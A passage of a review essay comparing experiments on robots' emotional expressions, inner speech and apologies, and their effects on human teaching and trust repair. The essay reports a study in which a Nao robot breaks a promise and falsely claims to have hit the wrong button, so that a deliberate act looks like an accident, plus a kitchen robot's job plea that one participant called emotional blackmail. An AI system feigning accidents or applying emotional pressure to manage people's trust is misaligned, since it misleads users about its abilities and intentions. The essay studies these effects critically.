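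Adding facial expressions to the speech mostly changed how people saw the robot socially. They rated the hybrid robot warmer than the one with only inner speech (p = 0.027) and more capable of feelings (p = 0.043). They rated the robot with only facial emotion more awkward than the one that talked (p = 0.037). Ratings of safety, comfort and reliability did not differ (p > 0.7). The hybrid was not the most transparent version, although Angelopoulos and colleagues had expected it to be.

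Inner speech can make a robot seem more alive even if it isn't learning and doesn't mention emotions. Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues (2023), in *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism*, had 51 people lay a virtual table with the robot Pepper, which either gave only short, formal feedback or also made informal comments to itself. They measured trust and impressions of the robot, but highlight the effects on perceived animacy and intelligence. Many people assigned to the robot without inner speech dropped out before meeting it, leaving 18 people in that group and 33 in the other, so the groups may have differed from the start. The robot with inner speech also said more, so it is hard to attribute the effects to inner speech in particular.

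### Showing what the robot has learned, without emotion

A robot can also tell its teacher what it has learned without expressing any emotion. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) had people teach sorting rules by putting objects into bins. As soon as the teacher picked up an object, the learner indicated the bin it predicted was correct. The researchers compared how well each teacher thought the learner understood a rule with how well it performed. None of the experiments in which people taught emotional robots made this comparison.

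In an online version with 87 people, an animated learner moved to its chosen bin and announced its guess. This made teachers' estimates more accurate in several conditions. It also improved learning when the learner started with a strong bias towards the nearest bin, because teachers gave it more examples that contradicted the bias. When the learner could not represent an object's shape, and so could never learn one of the rules, teachers spent longer trying to teach it but formed a more realistic view of its ability.

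The researchers then replaced the announcement with the gaze of a PR2, a large two-armed robot, without explaining what the gaze meant. Only nine of 17 people realised that it related to the robot's idea of the sorting rule. Others thought the robot was watching where the object came from, or mistook its glance at the bin in front of it for a nod of acknowledgement, a social misreading similar to those iCub's face produced. The nine who understood chose more useful examples when the robot gave feedback, judged its grasp of one of the two rules more accurately, and ended up with a better-trained robot. The other eight showed none of these benefits.

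Huang and colleagues advise treating these results as trends because the study had so few participants. Everyone taught the robot without feedback first, so practice could have helped them the second time. But practice alone would not obviously help only the participants who had understood the gaze. The robot also turned its head faster when it was more confident, and almost nobody noticed. This is discouraging for designs that express hope through the speed of a movement.

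### Comparing the signals by what they depended on

The experiments give a clearer picture if we group the signals by the information behind them instead of by whether they look emotional.

| What the signal depended on | Signal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's next action | iCub's gaze | Earlier feedback |
| What the robot thinks the teacher should do next | PR2's gaze | Better teaching, among people who understood it |
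| Confidence in an action | iCub's hesitation | People sometimes misread the action |
| Confidence in an action | Hope and fear in the Mastermind game | No significant improvement |
| The last error | iCub's face | Less revealing than movement |
| The last error | Furhat's face or inner speech | People stopped earlier with speech, but were no more accurate |
| The last error and a predicted one | Nao's joy, distress, hope and fear | No detectable effect on teaching or learning |

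The most helpful signals identified a particular ball or bin early enough for the teacher to respond. Joy and distress come after the event and show only that something went better or worse than predicted. Nao expressed hope and fear early enough, and in one version also named the colour, but the teacher could do little in response.

These experiments used different robots, tasks and measures, so comparing them can't prove that gaze is better than emotion. They differ most in how they measured understanding. Huang and colleagues compared people's judgements with the robot's actual learning, as did the Furhat experiment. In the Mastermind experiment, people reported what they believed, while the first iCub experiment and the Delft one relied on teaching behaviour and on impressions such as animacy and likeability.

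Seeing where temporal-difference errors occurred can help a teacher. In *Guide Me Through the Unexpected* (2025), 12 people taught a robot by demonstration, with and without a visual display of how far its results deviated from its predictions. Without the display, they gave demonstrations where the robot failed, but with it they concentrated on places where the deviation was large. In a follow-up simulation, diverse, widely spread demonstrations mattered for how well the robot learned, so the display should help most when it draws teachers to places they would otherwise have neglected. A distressed face could show teachers that the robot's predictions were wrong, but not where to give the next demonstration.

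## Experiments on emotion after mistakes and in trust games

Wang's rescue agent made no deliberate mistakes, but other researchers have deliberately put trust at risk by having a robot drop an egg, give dangerous advice, break a promise or keep someone's coins. In some cases the robot also shows emotion. People tend to prefer a robot that expresses regret about its own error, and they sometimes report trusting it more. But in one game, people trusted a robot slightly less when it reacted emotionally to their decisions. Few of the experiments can show whether people trusted the robot as much as it deserved.

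### A kitchen robot that drops an egg

*Believing in BERT* (Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues, 2016) asked people to hire a kitchen assistant. BERT2, a humanoid upper body with a digital face, handed each person polystyrene eggs and salt for an omelette. The robot played three candidates for the job, in an order that varied from person to person. Candidates A and B were silent. Candidate C asked whether the person was ready for each item. When it dropped an egg, it said "I'm sorry" with an exaggerated sad face and announced that it would try something different.

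The researchers recruited 23 people aged 22 to 72, and discarded the data of two for whom the robot malfunctioned.

| Candidate | What it did | Chosen by | Trust (1–5) | Satisfaction (1–5) | Frustration (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dropped nothing, silent | 6 | 2.57 | 2.23 | 2.52 |
| B | Dropped an egg and tried another way, silent | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.80 |
| C | Dropped an egg and tried another way, talking and showing regret | 15 | 2.66 | 2.76 | 2.23 |

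Candidate C took about two minutes (50%) longer than the others, and its speech recognition failed in at least nine of the 21 runs. Even so, people felt less rushed with C than with A, and three said A seemed slow.

Hamacher and colleagues conclude that most people prefer an expressive robot (C) to a more efficient one (A). The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that C did better than B. People trusted C significantly more than B, but trust in C and A did not differ significantly, and C's lead over A in satisfaction was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The 15 to 6 preference for C over A is not conclusive either, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time if people chose by tossing a coin.

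C also differed from B in several ways. It talked, warned people what was coming, apologised and looked sad. One participant who chose C explained that its speech "stopped me wondering what was happening next", which is a benefit of information rather than emotion. A fairer comparison would include a robot that says, with a neutral face, "I dropped the egg. I'll hand you the next one differently." At least six people reacted visibly to the sad face and three seemed to mirror it, but we can't tell how much it contributed to their trust.

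Choosing a robot is also different from trusting it correctly. People trusted C about as much as they trusted A, although A never dropped anything. They may have liked C so much that they overlooked its error, or they may have reasoned that a robot that notices its errors is worth relying on even if it makes a few. To find out, an experimenter could watch how people handle the next egg, such as whether they cup both hands under it.

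The robot's expressiveness also had a drawback. At the end, C asked each person whether it had got the job, and accepted only "yes" or "no". One woman said yes but then chose A on the questionnaire. Another participant wrote "emotional blackmail" on his notepad. A third thought the robot looked sad when he turned it down, although its face had not changed.

### A robot that reacts to how people treat its coins

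People in the kitchen experiment risked only a polystyrene egg, whereas players in the *coin entrustment game* can lose coins. The game measures trust and cooperation separately. In each round, both players secretly entrust between one and ten coins to each other. Each then decides whether to keep or return the coins they received. If a player returns the coins, the original owner gets double the amount.

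Suppose a woman entrusts six coins to a robot, which entrusts four to her. She will get twelve coins if the robot returns hers, and lose the six if it doesn't. She can keep the robot's four coins, or return them so that the robot gets eight. The number of coins she entrusts shows her trust, because those are the coins she could lose. Her decision about the robot's coins shows her cooperation, because keeping them always earns her more in the current round. She could trust the robot without cooperating, for example by entrusting ten coins to a robot she considers naive and keeping everything it entrusts to her.

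*The Emotional Dilemma* (Becker, Rueda and colleagues, 2023) analysed the games of 41 people who each played 16 rounds with NICO, a humanoid robot. Players did not know how many rounds there would be, and their scores went on an anonymous public leaderboard. The robot returned their coins in every round except the eighth. It then admitted, "Perhaps I tried too hard to maximize my coins", and said it should not do that again.

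For 20 of the players, the robot responded to each decision with emotional gestures, a happy or sad face, and a comment that began with an interjection as an emotional tag, such as "Hooray! You gave the coins back" or "Owww, I see you kept the coins". For the other 21, it made the same kind of comment without the interjection and kept its face and gestures neutral.

| Measure | Emotional robot | Neutral robot | p-value |
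|---|---|---|---|
| Coins entrusted per round | 6.38 | 6.88 | 0.015 |
| Times the player returned the robot's coins | 71% | 82% | 0.001 |
| Player's anxiety | 1.95 | 1.44 | 0.001 |
| Animacy (1–5) | 3.18 | 2.66 | 0.043 |

The p-values for coins and cooperation look too small for 41 people. They are consistent with an analysis that treats all 656 decisions (41 players times 16 rounds) as independent, although a cautious person tends to be cautious in every round. The evidence for a difference is probably much weaker than it appears, especially for the half-coin gap.

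Becker and colleagues' correlations give little support to their suggestion that anxiety reduced trust and cooperation. Players' anxiety was almost unrelated to how many coins they entrusted (−0.03) and only weakly related to how often they cooperated (−0.13, not significant). Their trust was more strongly correlated with how intelligent they thought the robot was (0.33). The emotional robot seems to have made people more anxious, but something else may have made them less trusting.

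After the robot kept the coins in round eight, players with the neutral robot entrusted it with 6.00 coins on average, down from 7.95 (p = 0.039). Becker and colleagues report no significant drop for the emotional robot and suggest that emotional robots could be more resilient to breaches of trust. That is possible, but they don't report testing whether the two drops differed in size. With about 20 people in each group, chance could easily make one drop significant and the other not. Cooperation did not fall noticeably in either group.

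Players trusted the emotional robot less, and in this game caution was a mistake because the robot returned the coins in 15 of 16 rounds. A player who always entrusted ten coins would have got back 18.75 on average. Both groups trusted the robot too little, and those with the emotional robot were slightly further from the best strategy. In the kitchen, by contrast, people placed extra trust in a robot that had dropped an egg. An emotional display therefore can't be judged only by whether it raises or lowers trust.

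### Trust before and after a sad apology

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) measured trust after each event, whereas Hamacher and colleagues asked about it only once, at the end. Thirty students worked with a four-legged robot that had an arm, a small screen and a speaker. In one task the robot fetched foam bricks for a wall, and in the other it counted the bricks left in a storage area.

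In each task, the robot first succeeded, showed a glad face and gave a brief confirmation. It then failed, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. The averages below are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Moment | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| Before working with the robot | 65.3 | Not measured separately |
| After a success and a glad face | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After a failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
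| After a sad face and an apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a short pause to reflect | 65.2 | 61.0 |

When the robot failed to fetch a brick, trust fell by 19.5 points, and it rose by 8.6 after the apology. Naderi and colleagues therefore say that the apology repaired 44% of the lost trust, compared with 38% for counting. The recovery barely changed during the pause of a few minutes, but the experiment didn't test whether it would last for days.

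These percentages may overstate the apology's effect, because people may calm down after a failure whatever the robot does. Every participant received the apology, so the experiment didn't measure how far trust would have recovered if the robot had stayed silent. The robot also combined the face, the apology and the request for a second chance, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

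Answers to individual questions suggest that much of the recovery was in how people felt about the robot. The 14 items included "friendly" and "pleasant to interact with", which the standard short form of the Trust Perception Scale omits. After the apology in the fetching task, ratings of warmth returned to the high 70s, above where they had started, while ratings of competence rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. This difference is sensible, because an apology is some evidence of good manners but very little that the robot can now do the task.

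After one failure, 90% of participants said they would give the robot another chance at a similar task, but only 63% said so after two. Some participants commented that on a noisy building site, quick corrective action is worth more than an apology. Naderi and colleagues recommend that a robot reporting a count show a photo or a confidence score so that workers can check whether the count is right.

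### Regret with the facts held constant

*Trust repair in human-agent teams* (Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues, 2021) came closest to isolating the effect of regret. Sixty-six people played a military game in which a virtual robot said it had detected no enemies and advised them to move forward. An enemy then appeared. In every version, the robot admitted, "The advice I gave you was wrong." For some players it also explained that it had misclassified the enemy because they were carrying an ally's weapon. For some it added "I am really sorry", and for some it added both.

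| Added to the admission | People | Did trust rise afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | Not significantly (p = 0.199) |
| Explanation | 18 | Not significantly (p = 0.142) |
| Regret | 16 | Borderline (p = 0.056) |
| Explanation and regret | 18 | Yes (p < 0.001) |

Kox and colleagues conclude that regret was crucial, and that it worked best with an explanation. This is the most direct evidence that an emotional phrase can add something to the facts. However, before the robot apologised, the group that would hear both had already lost more trust than the groups that would hear only one, presumably by chance, since all the groups had been treated the same until then. This group therefore had more trust to regain, and it still ended with less trust than the players who heard only the admission. The apology also did not affect how willing people were to follow the robot's next piece of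 advice.

The explanation reassured some players but made others uneasy, because they learned from it that the robot was working at the limit of its abilities. Their unease was reasonable, since a system that mistakes an enemy for an ally because of his weapon may do so again. An explanation that lowers trust in such a system could therefore be useful.

Adding an apologetic face to an apology in words seems to achieve little. In *What Makes an Apology More Effective?*, Lu, Konishi and colleagues (2022) had 1,074 people in the United States imagine that their usual navigation system had made a mistake. The mildest error delayed them by five minutes, and the worst left them stranded in the mountains. Everyone read an apology, and some also saw a sorry-looking emoji or cartoon car. Trust ended 20 to 31 points below its starting level on a 100-point scale, depending on how serious the error was.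 The pictures made no significant difference, and people's opinions of them were polarised. A sample this large would probably have revealed a substantial benefit, at least for imagined errors on a screen. These results are compatible with those of Kox and colleagues, who varied whether the robot said sorry, because Lu and colleagues varied only how sorry the system looked.

The timing of an apology may matter too. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, tested apologies and promises from a robot in a simulated office evacuation. According to Kox and colleagues, an apology in that work helped only if it came when people next had to decide whether to trust the robot, not immediately after the error. Kox and colleagues think their own result contradicts this, although their robot apologised a few moments before giving its next piece of advice, and so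 shortly before people had to decide again.

*Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (Wadley-Michigan, 2023) reports an experiment in which apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to restore trust fully after three mistakes. In *Robot Broken Promise?*, an online study of repeated failures, trust fell significantly more when the robot made a promise and broke it than when it gave a general apology. Adding "It won't happen again" to make a robot's regret sound sincere therefore risks losing more trust unless the fault is fixed.

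Kim, Cha and Jo (2026), in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*, plan to compare a robot's humorous apologies with generic ones in a simulated warehouse. They expect humour to help after small errors, but to lose its advantage or backfire after serious ones.

### Why the results conflict

The most obvious difference between the kitchen and the coin game is that BERT2 expressed regret about its own mistake, while NICO commented on the player's behaviour. NICO's "Owww" could easily feel like a reproach. People were comfortable with BERT2's regret but uncomfortable when it asked them directly to judge it, which, like NICO's comments, drew attention to how they were treating the robot. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by having the same robot express both kinds of emotion in the same task.

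Competition is a less convincing explanation, because both players in the coin game do well if they continue to return the coins, although each is tempted to keep them. Becker and colleagues also cite conflicting results from similar games. In one experiment a robot's emotional expressions encouraged cooperation, in another they could make people more competitive, and in a third it made no difference whether the robot seemed sad or angry.

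It also matters whether the robot seems to have done harm by accident or by choice. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) had 44 students follow a virtual partner, either a soldier or a robot, through an area with hidden explosives. After a nearby explosion, the partner said either that its sensor had been too weak or that it had chosen the quickest route to save time. Both explanations acknowledged the danger without expressing regret.

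Students who heard about the weak sensor raised their rating of the partner's benevolence from 3.1 to 3.8 out of 5, while those who heard about the deliberate choice lowered it from 3.2 to 2.7. The results were similar for the soldier and the robot. Plain facts can therefore restore belief in a partner's goodwill if they show that it meant no harm. BERT2's dropped egg looked like an accident, but NICO came close to admitting greed.

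A robot can also use an emotional exclamation to make a deliberate act look like an accident. In *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019), 82 people competed against a small Nao robot at shooting asteroids. The robot promised not to use a power-up that immobilised the other player's spaceship, then used it anyway, exclaiming either "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!" or "Yes! You're immobilized!" After the round, the robot either apologised or denied using the power-up.

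In the next round, each player received a power-up and could immobilise the robot or destroy asteroids. Destroying asteroids earned more points on average (90 versus 58), so players who immobilised the robot usually gave up points to do so.

| Robot's exclamation | What it said afterwards | Players who immobilised it at the first chance |
|---|---|---|
| "Oh no!" | Apology | 14.3% |
| "Oh no!" | Denial | 28.6% |
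| "Yes!" | Apology | 30% |
| "Yes!" | Denial | 60% |

The gloating robot that denied everything provoked by far the most retaliation. Yet on the questionnaire after the game, players did not report trusting it significantly less than the other versions. Sebo and colleagues suggest that the retaliation was an immediate, visceral response and the questionnaire a more considered one. The exclamation also no longer affected retaliation by the players' second power-up.

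In the military game, stated and behavioural trust differed in the opposite direction. Regret seemed to raise the trust people reported but did not make them more willing to take advice. So a study that measures coins and one that uses a questionnaire can produce different results even if emotion has the same effect in both. Questionnaires also differ from one another. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that failures of competence mainly harmed trust in a robot's performance, while failures of integrity did more harm to moral trust, a difference that a single average would hide.

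### Whether an apology informs or only soothes

A robot's expression of regret can help people decide whether to step in after a mistake. In Robohub's *People favour expressive, communicative robots over efficient and effective ones* (2016), Hamacher suggests that BERT2's sad face reassured people that it "knew" it had made a mistake. A robot that detects it has dropped an egg will probably try again, while one that doesn't may carry on as if the egg were still in its hand.

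But Hamacher and colleagues programmed both the dropped egg and the apology in advance, so BERT2's sad face did not show that it could detect anything. Nao's "Oh no!" was worse because it was false. The robot did not hit a wrong button in any version of the game, and its program made it break the promise every time. Even so, people were more lenient when it claimed to have made a mistake. Sebo and colleagues warn that presenting a deliberate act as an accident could mislead people about a robot's abilities and intentions.

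In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) varied how much a robot seemed to know about its failures. Fifty-four people solved puzzles with a robot arm that froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to grasp one. After a failure, the robot said nothing, gave a vague apology ("Something might have gone wrong with me") or apologised and identified the problem ("I didn't fully close my gripper"). People rated the robot higher when it gave either apology than when it said nothing, particularly after grasping and planning failures.

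The vague apology contained almost no information about what went wrong, so its success suggests that people value some acknowledgement even without a diagnosis. This result doesn't show that they value regret, because both messages included an apology and no version gave the diagnosis alone. The robot that named a grasping or planning failure also corrected it, which could have raised its ratings even if the robot had said nothing.

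In most of these experiments, people could see the error, such as a fallen egg, the appearance of an enemy or a misplaced puzzle piece. A signal of regret would be much more useful after an error that people would otherwise miss, such as a wrong count of bricks in another room. It would also be more dangerous in such cases, because the robot can't apologise for mistakes it doesn't detect, and a worker who has learned to wait for the apology may stop checking the count.

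## A three-month trial, and what simplified scenarios leave out

The people in most of these experiments spent minutes with the robot, whereas a rescue worker or a patient might listen to one for months. In one three-month trial, Kaptein varied whether a system's explanations to children with type 1 diabetes contained emotion words. He found no difference between emotional and plain explanations, but did find weak evidence that the children followed more of the system's suggestions when it gave no explanation.

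### Suggestions for children with diabetes

The trial was part of PAL, a European project that built a "personal assistant for a healthy lifestyle" to help children manage their own diabetes. Hospitals in the Netherlands and Italy recruited 48 children aged 6 to 14. At the hospital, each child met a Nao robot and worked with a health professional to set learning goals, such as recognising a "hypo" (low blood sugar). The child then took home a tablet with an on-screen version of the robot and could use it as much or as little as they liked for two and a half to three months. So the children heard most of the explanations alone, from an avatar rather than a physical robot.

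The avatar could explain why it had asked a quiz question, given a tip or suggested an activity. The suggestions matter most for the results. Whenever a child logged in, the app listed four activities and the avatar recommended the first one. In the goal version, the avatar added a plain reason ("I want you to learn..."). In the affective version, it gave the same reason in the "It would make me happy" wording. In the third version, it only made the recommendation ("Let's do the first activity").

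Every child rotated through all three versions. At first the app switched versions every week. Kaptein later made it switch at every log-in, because many children used the app actively for only a week or two of the three months and hadn't seen enough of each version. The 47 children whose data he could use logged in between 1 and 55 times, with an average of 19.

Kaptein measured motivation by what the children did:

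| Behaviour | Children in the comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz questions answered before stopping | 21 | No significant difference (p = 0.29) |
| Extra tips requested | 47 | No significant difference (p = 0.18) |
| Suggestions followed | 15 | 23% without explanation, 7% with a goal, 11% with an emotion (p = 0.037) |
| Explanations requested | 3 asked in both styles | Too few to compare |

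Kaptein couldn't analyse the last row, but it shows that the children seldom asked for explanations. During quizzes and tips, the avatar usually displayed a question mark they could press to get one. They may have heard enough already, since the avatar also explained about a fifth of its questions and tips without being asked.

The evidence for the large drop in suggestions followed is weak. Only the second phase of the trial included suggestions, and only 15 children provided data on all three versions. No two versions differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Kaptein then pooled the two kinds of explanation and found that children followed 9% of explained suggestions, compared with 23% of unexplained ones (p = 0.011), but he added this test after the planned comparisons were inconclusive. The overall result (p = 0.037) was also the only significant one of three such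 tests, and it would not remain significant after correction for all three.

The percentages are probably also based on very few decisions. If a child logged in 18 times and saw each version six times, a rate of 23% would mean following one or two of six suggestions, and a rate of 9% would mean following one at most. A few children having a bad week could produce much of the difference.

The affective version did slightly better than the goal version (11% against 7%, p = 0.62). The 95% confidence interval for that 4-point difference, calculated here from Kaptein's figures, is roughly −13 to +21 points. The trial therefore can't rule out that emotional wording helps a fair amount, or that it does harm.

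### Three readings of the drop

In *Evaluating Cognitive and Affective Intelligent Agent Explanations in a Long-Term Health-Support Application*, Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2019) call the lower figures for explained suggestions surprising, because research on teaching suggests that people are more motivated to learn when they know why they should. The dissertation gives three possible reasons for the lower figures.

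Children who skipped the longer messages and chose at random would have picked the recommended activity, one of four, about 25% of the time. That is close to the rate without an explanation but well above the 9% with one, so random choice explains the result poorly. To get down to 9%, the children must have avoided the recommended activity or closed the list without choosing anything. Kaptein counted both as rejections, so we can't tell which they did. If they mostly closed the list, the longer text may have put them off the app for that session.

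The children may instead have read the explanation and decided that they already knew what the activity would teach them. A child who can already recognise a hypo has good reason to skip a quiz about it, and an explanation that helps her decide this has improved her understanding, even though it lowers her motivation score.

They also sometimes became stubborn and thought something like "I don't feel like practising that". Emotional wording could plausibly reduce or increase this stubbornness, since "It would make me happy" can sound like a friendly wish or like pressure. The trial was too small to show either effect.

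I find the second reading the most interesting, because the avatar picked the goal it mentioned at random. A single video might help a child recognise a hypo, eat more vegetables and talk to friends about diabetes. If the avatar happened to mention the hypo, a child who already knew about hypos might reject a video that would have taught her the other two things. The explanation would be true of the video, but it wouldn't be why the app had ranked the video first. The trial therefore tested whether hearing *a* reason motivates children, and we can't learn from it what would happen if a robot gave its actual reason.

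Like the reason, the emotion in the explanation was not authentic. Kaptein did not use his model of hope and fear here, partly because he wanted to control the exact wording and partly because such a model produces several emotions at once, and nobody knew which of them an explanation should mention, or when.

Kaptein recommends that researchers in future trials sometimes ask children why they chose an activity. The project's constraints had ruled this out, but it would distinguish the three readings with fairly little effort. He also leaves trust and understanding to future work. Whether a child follows a suggestion does not establish whether they understand or trust the system.

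### How the scenarios compare

Three more recent experiments help show what researchers usually simplify. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) had people make decisions face to face with a robot that was either animated or still. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) compared a robot that offered encouragement and sympathy with a neutral one, both operating without human help. *Xpress* (2025) introduced a system that uses language models to generate a robot's facial expressions to suit the conversation.

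| Study | Task | Length | Robot | Source of the expression | Stakes | Was understanding tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaptein, diabetes trial | Quizzes, tips and suggested activities | 2.5 to 3 months | Avatar at home, Nao at the hospital | Scripted | Learning to manage diabetes | No |
| Kaptein, coping videos | Explaining a filmed conversation | One-minute video | Pepper on video | Scripted | None | No |
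| Wang | Rescue game | Five minutes | On screen | Scripted | Game points | No |
| Matarese and Sciutti | Teaching an order of balls | Two sessions | iCub | State-based | None | No |
| Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens | Teaching three colours | One lesson | Nao | State-based | None | No |
| Angelopoulos, Di Martino and colleagues | Watching a robot learn a puzzle | One learning process | Furhat over a video link | State-based | None | Yes, by when people pressed "stop" |
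| Hamacher and colleagues | Making a mock omelette | About 50 minutes for three robots and the questionnaires | BERT2 | Scripted | A polystyrene egg | No |
| Becker and colleagues | Coin game | 16 rounds | NICO | Scripted | An anonymous leaderboard | No |
| Naderi and colleagues | Fetching and counting foam bricks | Two tasks | Four-legged robot with an arm | Scripted | None | No |
| Topoglu and colleagues | Joint decisions | A set of conversations | Pepper | Gestures, eye contact and nods | A joint decision | No |
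| Heron and Lau | Two detective puzzles | About 15 minutes | Misty-II | Adapted to the person's apparent mood | None | No |
| *Xpress* | Conversation about well-being | About 20 minutes | Robot with a programmable face | Generated by language models | None | No |

The only long trial used scripted emotion, and the experiments with state-based emotion were all brief. A long trial would be more useful for state-based emotion, because people need time to learn what a state-based signal predicts, while a fixed phrase gives them no new information over time.

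The stakes are low in almost all of these studies, because no ethics committee would let a robot misdirect a real rescue. This makes trust scores hard to interpret, since a participant who says they trust a robot with a polystyrene egg loses nothing if they're wrong.

Language models have also blurred the distinction between scripted and state-based expression. Nobody writes *Xpress*'s expressions in advance, but they follow from the conversation and need not reflect the robot's own goals or confidence. Heron and Lau's sympathetic robot responded to the person's apparent frustration rather than to its own state. *Emo-H2A* (2026) comes closer to state-based emotion because it reads how positive and energetic the language model's internal activity is as the model produces each word, and moves a robot face to match. Other systems add an expression after the model has written its text.

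This ties the robot's facial expression to the model's internal activity, but perhaps not to what a human partner needs to know. When a language model describes a disaster, its internal activity may reflect the sadness of the subject, even if the robot is confident and its plan is going well. A study would have to test whether the expression changes when the robot is likely to be wrong, and whether people notice.

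### When the robot stops being new

*Novelty effects* are changes in behaviour that occur because something is new. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), a study of a navigation robot for blind people, cites research in which engagement with large displays and virtual-reality lessons surged at first and then settled. Its participants used the robot in three sessions over three weeks, which is long for the field.

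Most of the experiments in the table took place entirely within that initial surge. This probably favours emotional robots, which seem more novel. In the Delft experiment on teaching colours, novelty was the only rating on which the emotional robot clearly differed from the plain one. People liked Wang's emotional agent much more after five minutes, but we don't know whether that would last for weeks. Wang lists the short task as a limitation and notes that real teammates adjust to each other's signals gradually.

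Kaptein cites a long-term study of robots in homes, which found that people gave up on a robot early if it wasn't enjoyable and easy to use, and later if it wasn't useful. If the same is true of explanations, "I am concerned!" could help in the first week and be irrelevant by the tenth, while a fact about the rubble would remain useful.

Repetition adds to the problem. The children's avatar had three openings for its explanations and five endings for each type, so regular users must have heard the same phrases many times. Kaptein averaged the children's behaviour over the whole period, so we can't tell whether they welcomed the explanations at first and ignored them later. If Wang's agent said "I am concerned!" ten times every five minutes, its partner would hear it 960 times over an eight-hour shift.

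Short experiments probably overestimate the benefit of emotion that only makes a robot endearing, and underestimate the benefit of emotion that carries information. If a robot expresses its temporal-difference error, the signal fades as the robot learns, so people in a long trial might tire of it less quickly but also get less information from it.

Interest in a robot doesn't always fade, however. *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (2025) compared a robot and a chatbot that both used a language model to guide people through therapy exercises over several days. With the robot, the share of answers in which people actively engaged rose from 84% on the first day to 90% on the last. With the chatbot, it fell from 79% to 69%. The trends differed significantly (p = 0.03), but the study had only about 26 people, and the average difference between robot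 and chatbot was not significant. The experiment didn't vary emotion, but it suggests that a physical Nao might have held the children's attention better than an avatar on a tablet.

Recent home trials are still short. *ELLA* (2026) placed a storytelling robot that uses generative AI with families for eight days to help young children learn words. Its developers say eight days is too short to show whether families form habits around the robot. *Introducing M* (2026), which describes ELLA's hardware, reports 14 hours of interaction from 10 homes. That is an average of 84 minutes per home, about as long as two visits to the kitchen laboratory.

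Studies in public places often last longer, but their participants change. In *RoboCafé in the Open*, Pineda, Kushwaha and colleagues (2026) ran a coffee-making robot in a university building for 12 days. The robot used a language model to talk to customers. On some days it made small talk and acknowledged their feelings, and on others it talked only about the order. It received 148 orders from 108 customers, so at most 40 orders came from someone who had ordered before. Only nine customers experienced both styles. Pineda and colleagues write that most studies outside the laboratory share this weakness, because they combine encounters with different people and rarely follow one person through several.

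Even recognising returning customers was difficult, because the robot relied on the email addresses people typed in, which proved unreliable. The researchers had to identify people from video afterwards. Without a reliable way to recognise returning customers, a robot can't tell which people have already learned to read its expressions and which still need them explained.

### Errors that nobody planned

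Researchers usually plan a robot's mistakes, as they did with BERT2's dropped egg. This lets them show every participant the same mistake at the same moment, with the right expression ready.

Topoglu and colleagues also staged their errors. In their experiment, which they describe in Fortune (2026), Pepper interrupted people or pushed illogical suggestions during conversations with 50 participants. These errors reduced people's trust and the robot's influence on their decisions, and both fell further when the robot was animated. In the kitchen experiment, by contrast, people forgave an expressive robot. The difference may be that BERT2's expression acknowledged its error, while Pepper's gestures and nods would have accompanied good and bad advice alike.

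Heron and Lau had 29 people work with a Misty-II, a small mobile robot, to find out who had stolen another robot and where it was. In the first puzzle, people narrowed down 24 suspects by asking the robot yes-or-no questions aloud. In the second, they searched technical logs that the robot could not see, so it could only offer general advice. The researcher left the room, and the robot handled the conversation by itself.

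In five of the 29 sessions, speech recognition turned what the person said into fragments in more than 60% of exchanges, and the conversation collapsed, even though the room was quiet. Several participants spoke less fluent English than the sign-up process had suggested, which probably contributed. Even in the other 24 sessions, communication broke down in almost a quarter of exchanges.

Those five sessions greatly affect the result. Without them, people rated the sympathetic robot 67 out of 100 on one trust questionnaire, against 39 for the neutral robot. After adjusting for people's prior attitudes and fluency, Heron and Lau estimate the advantage at about 15 points. With all 29 sessions, the estimate falls to about 7 points, with a plausible range from −2 to 17. A study that excludes broken conversations therefore describes how much people trust the robot when it works, but a buyer would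 also want to know about the days when it fails.

Sympathy may not explain the 15 points. The robot that said things like "I can tell you're frustrated" also gave helpful guidance in 84% of exchanges, compared with 68% for the neutral one, and reasoned about the puzzle three times as often. People may have trusted it more because it was more helpful, which would be reasonable, though they did not solve significantly more of the puzzles with it.

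### What people see when a robot mishears them

Speech recognition can also fail without anyone noticing. For *Should robots display what they hear?*, Rudaz and Licoppe (2025) filmed visitors at a science museum in Paris talking to a Pepper robot whose tablet displayed its speech recognition output. In two encounters that they analyse closely, people first accepted something the robot said or did, such as a handshake, as a fitting response. After reading the tablet and realising that the robot had misheard them, they began to treat the same action as a mistake.

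Two encounters are too few to show how often this happens, but they show how an emotional response can seem right by luck. Suppose a woman tells a robot that her father has come home from hospital, and it recognises only the word "home". If it smiles, she will probably think that it understood her and is pleased. She will have read the smile correctly but drawn a false conclusion about the robot. This can't happen in an experiment with scripted speech, because the robot always "hears" the right words.

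Displaying the transcript exposes the error, which helps people calibrate their trust. But Rudaz and Licoppe found that as the conversation went on, people looked more at the tablet and less at the robot's head and gestures. If a robot has both a transcript and an expressive face, people may stop watching the face. Rudaz and Licoppe warn against displaying transcripts by default. I would hesitate to apply that advice to a rescue robot, because catching a misheard room number matters more in a rescue than keeping the conversation smooth.

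### People who did not choose to watch

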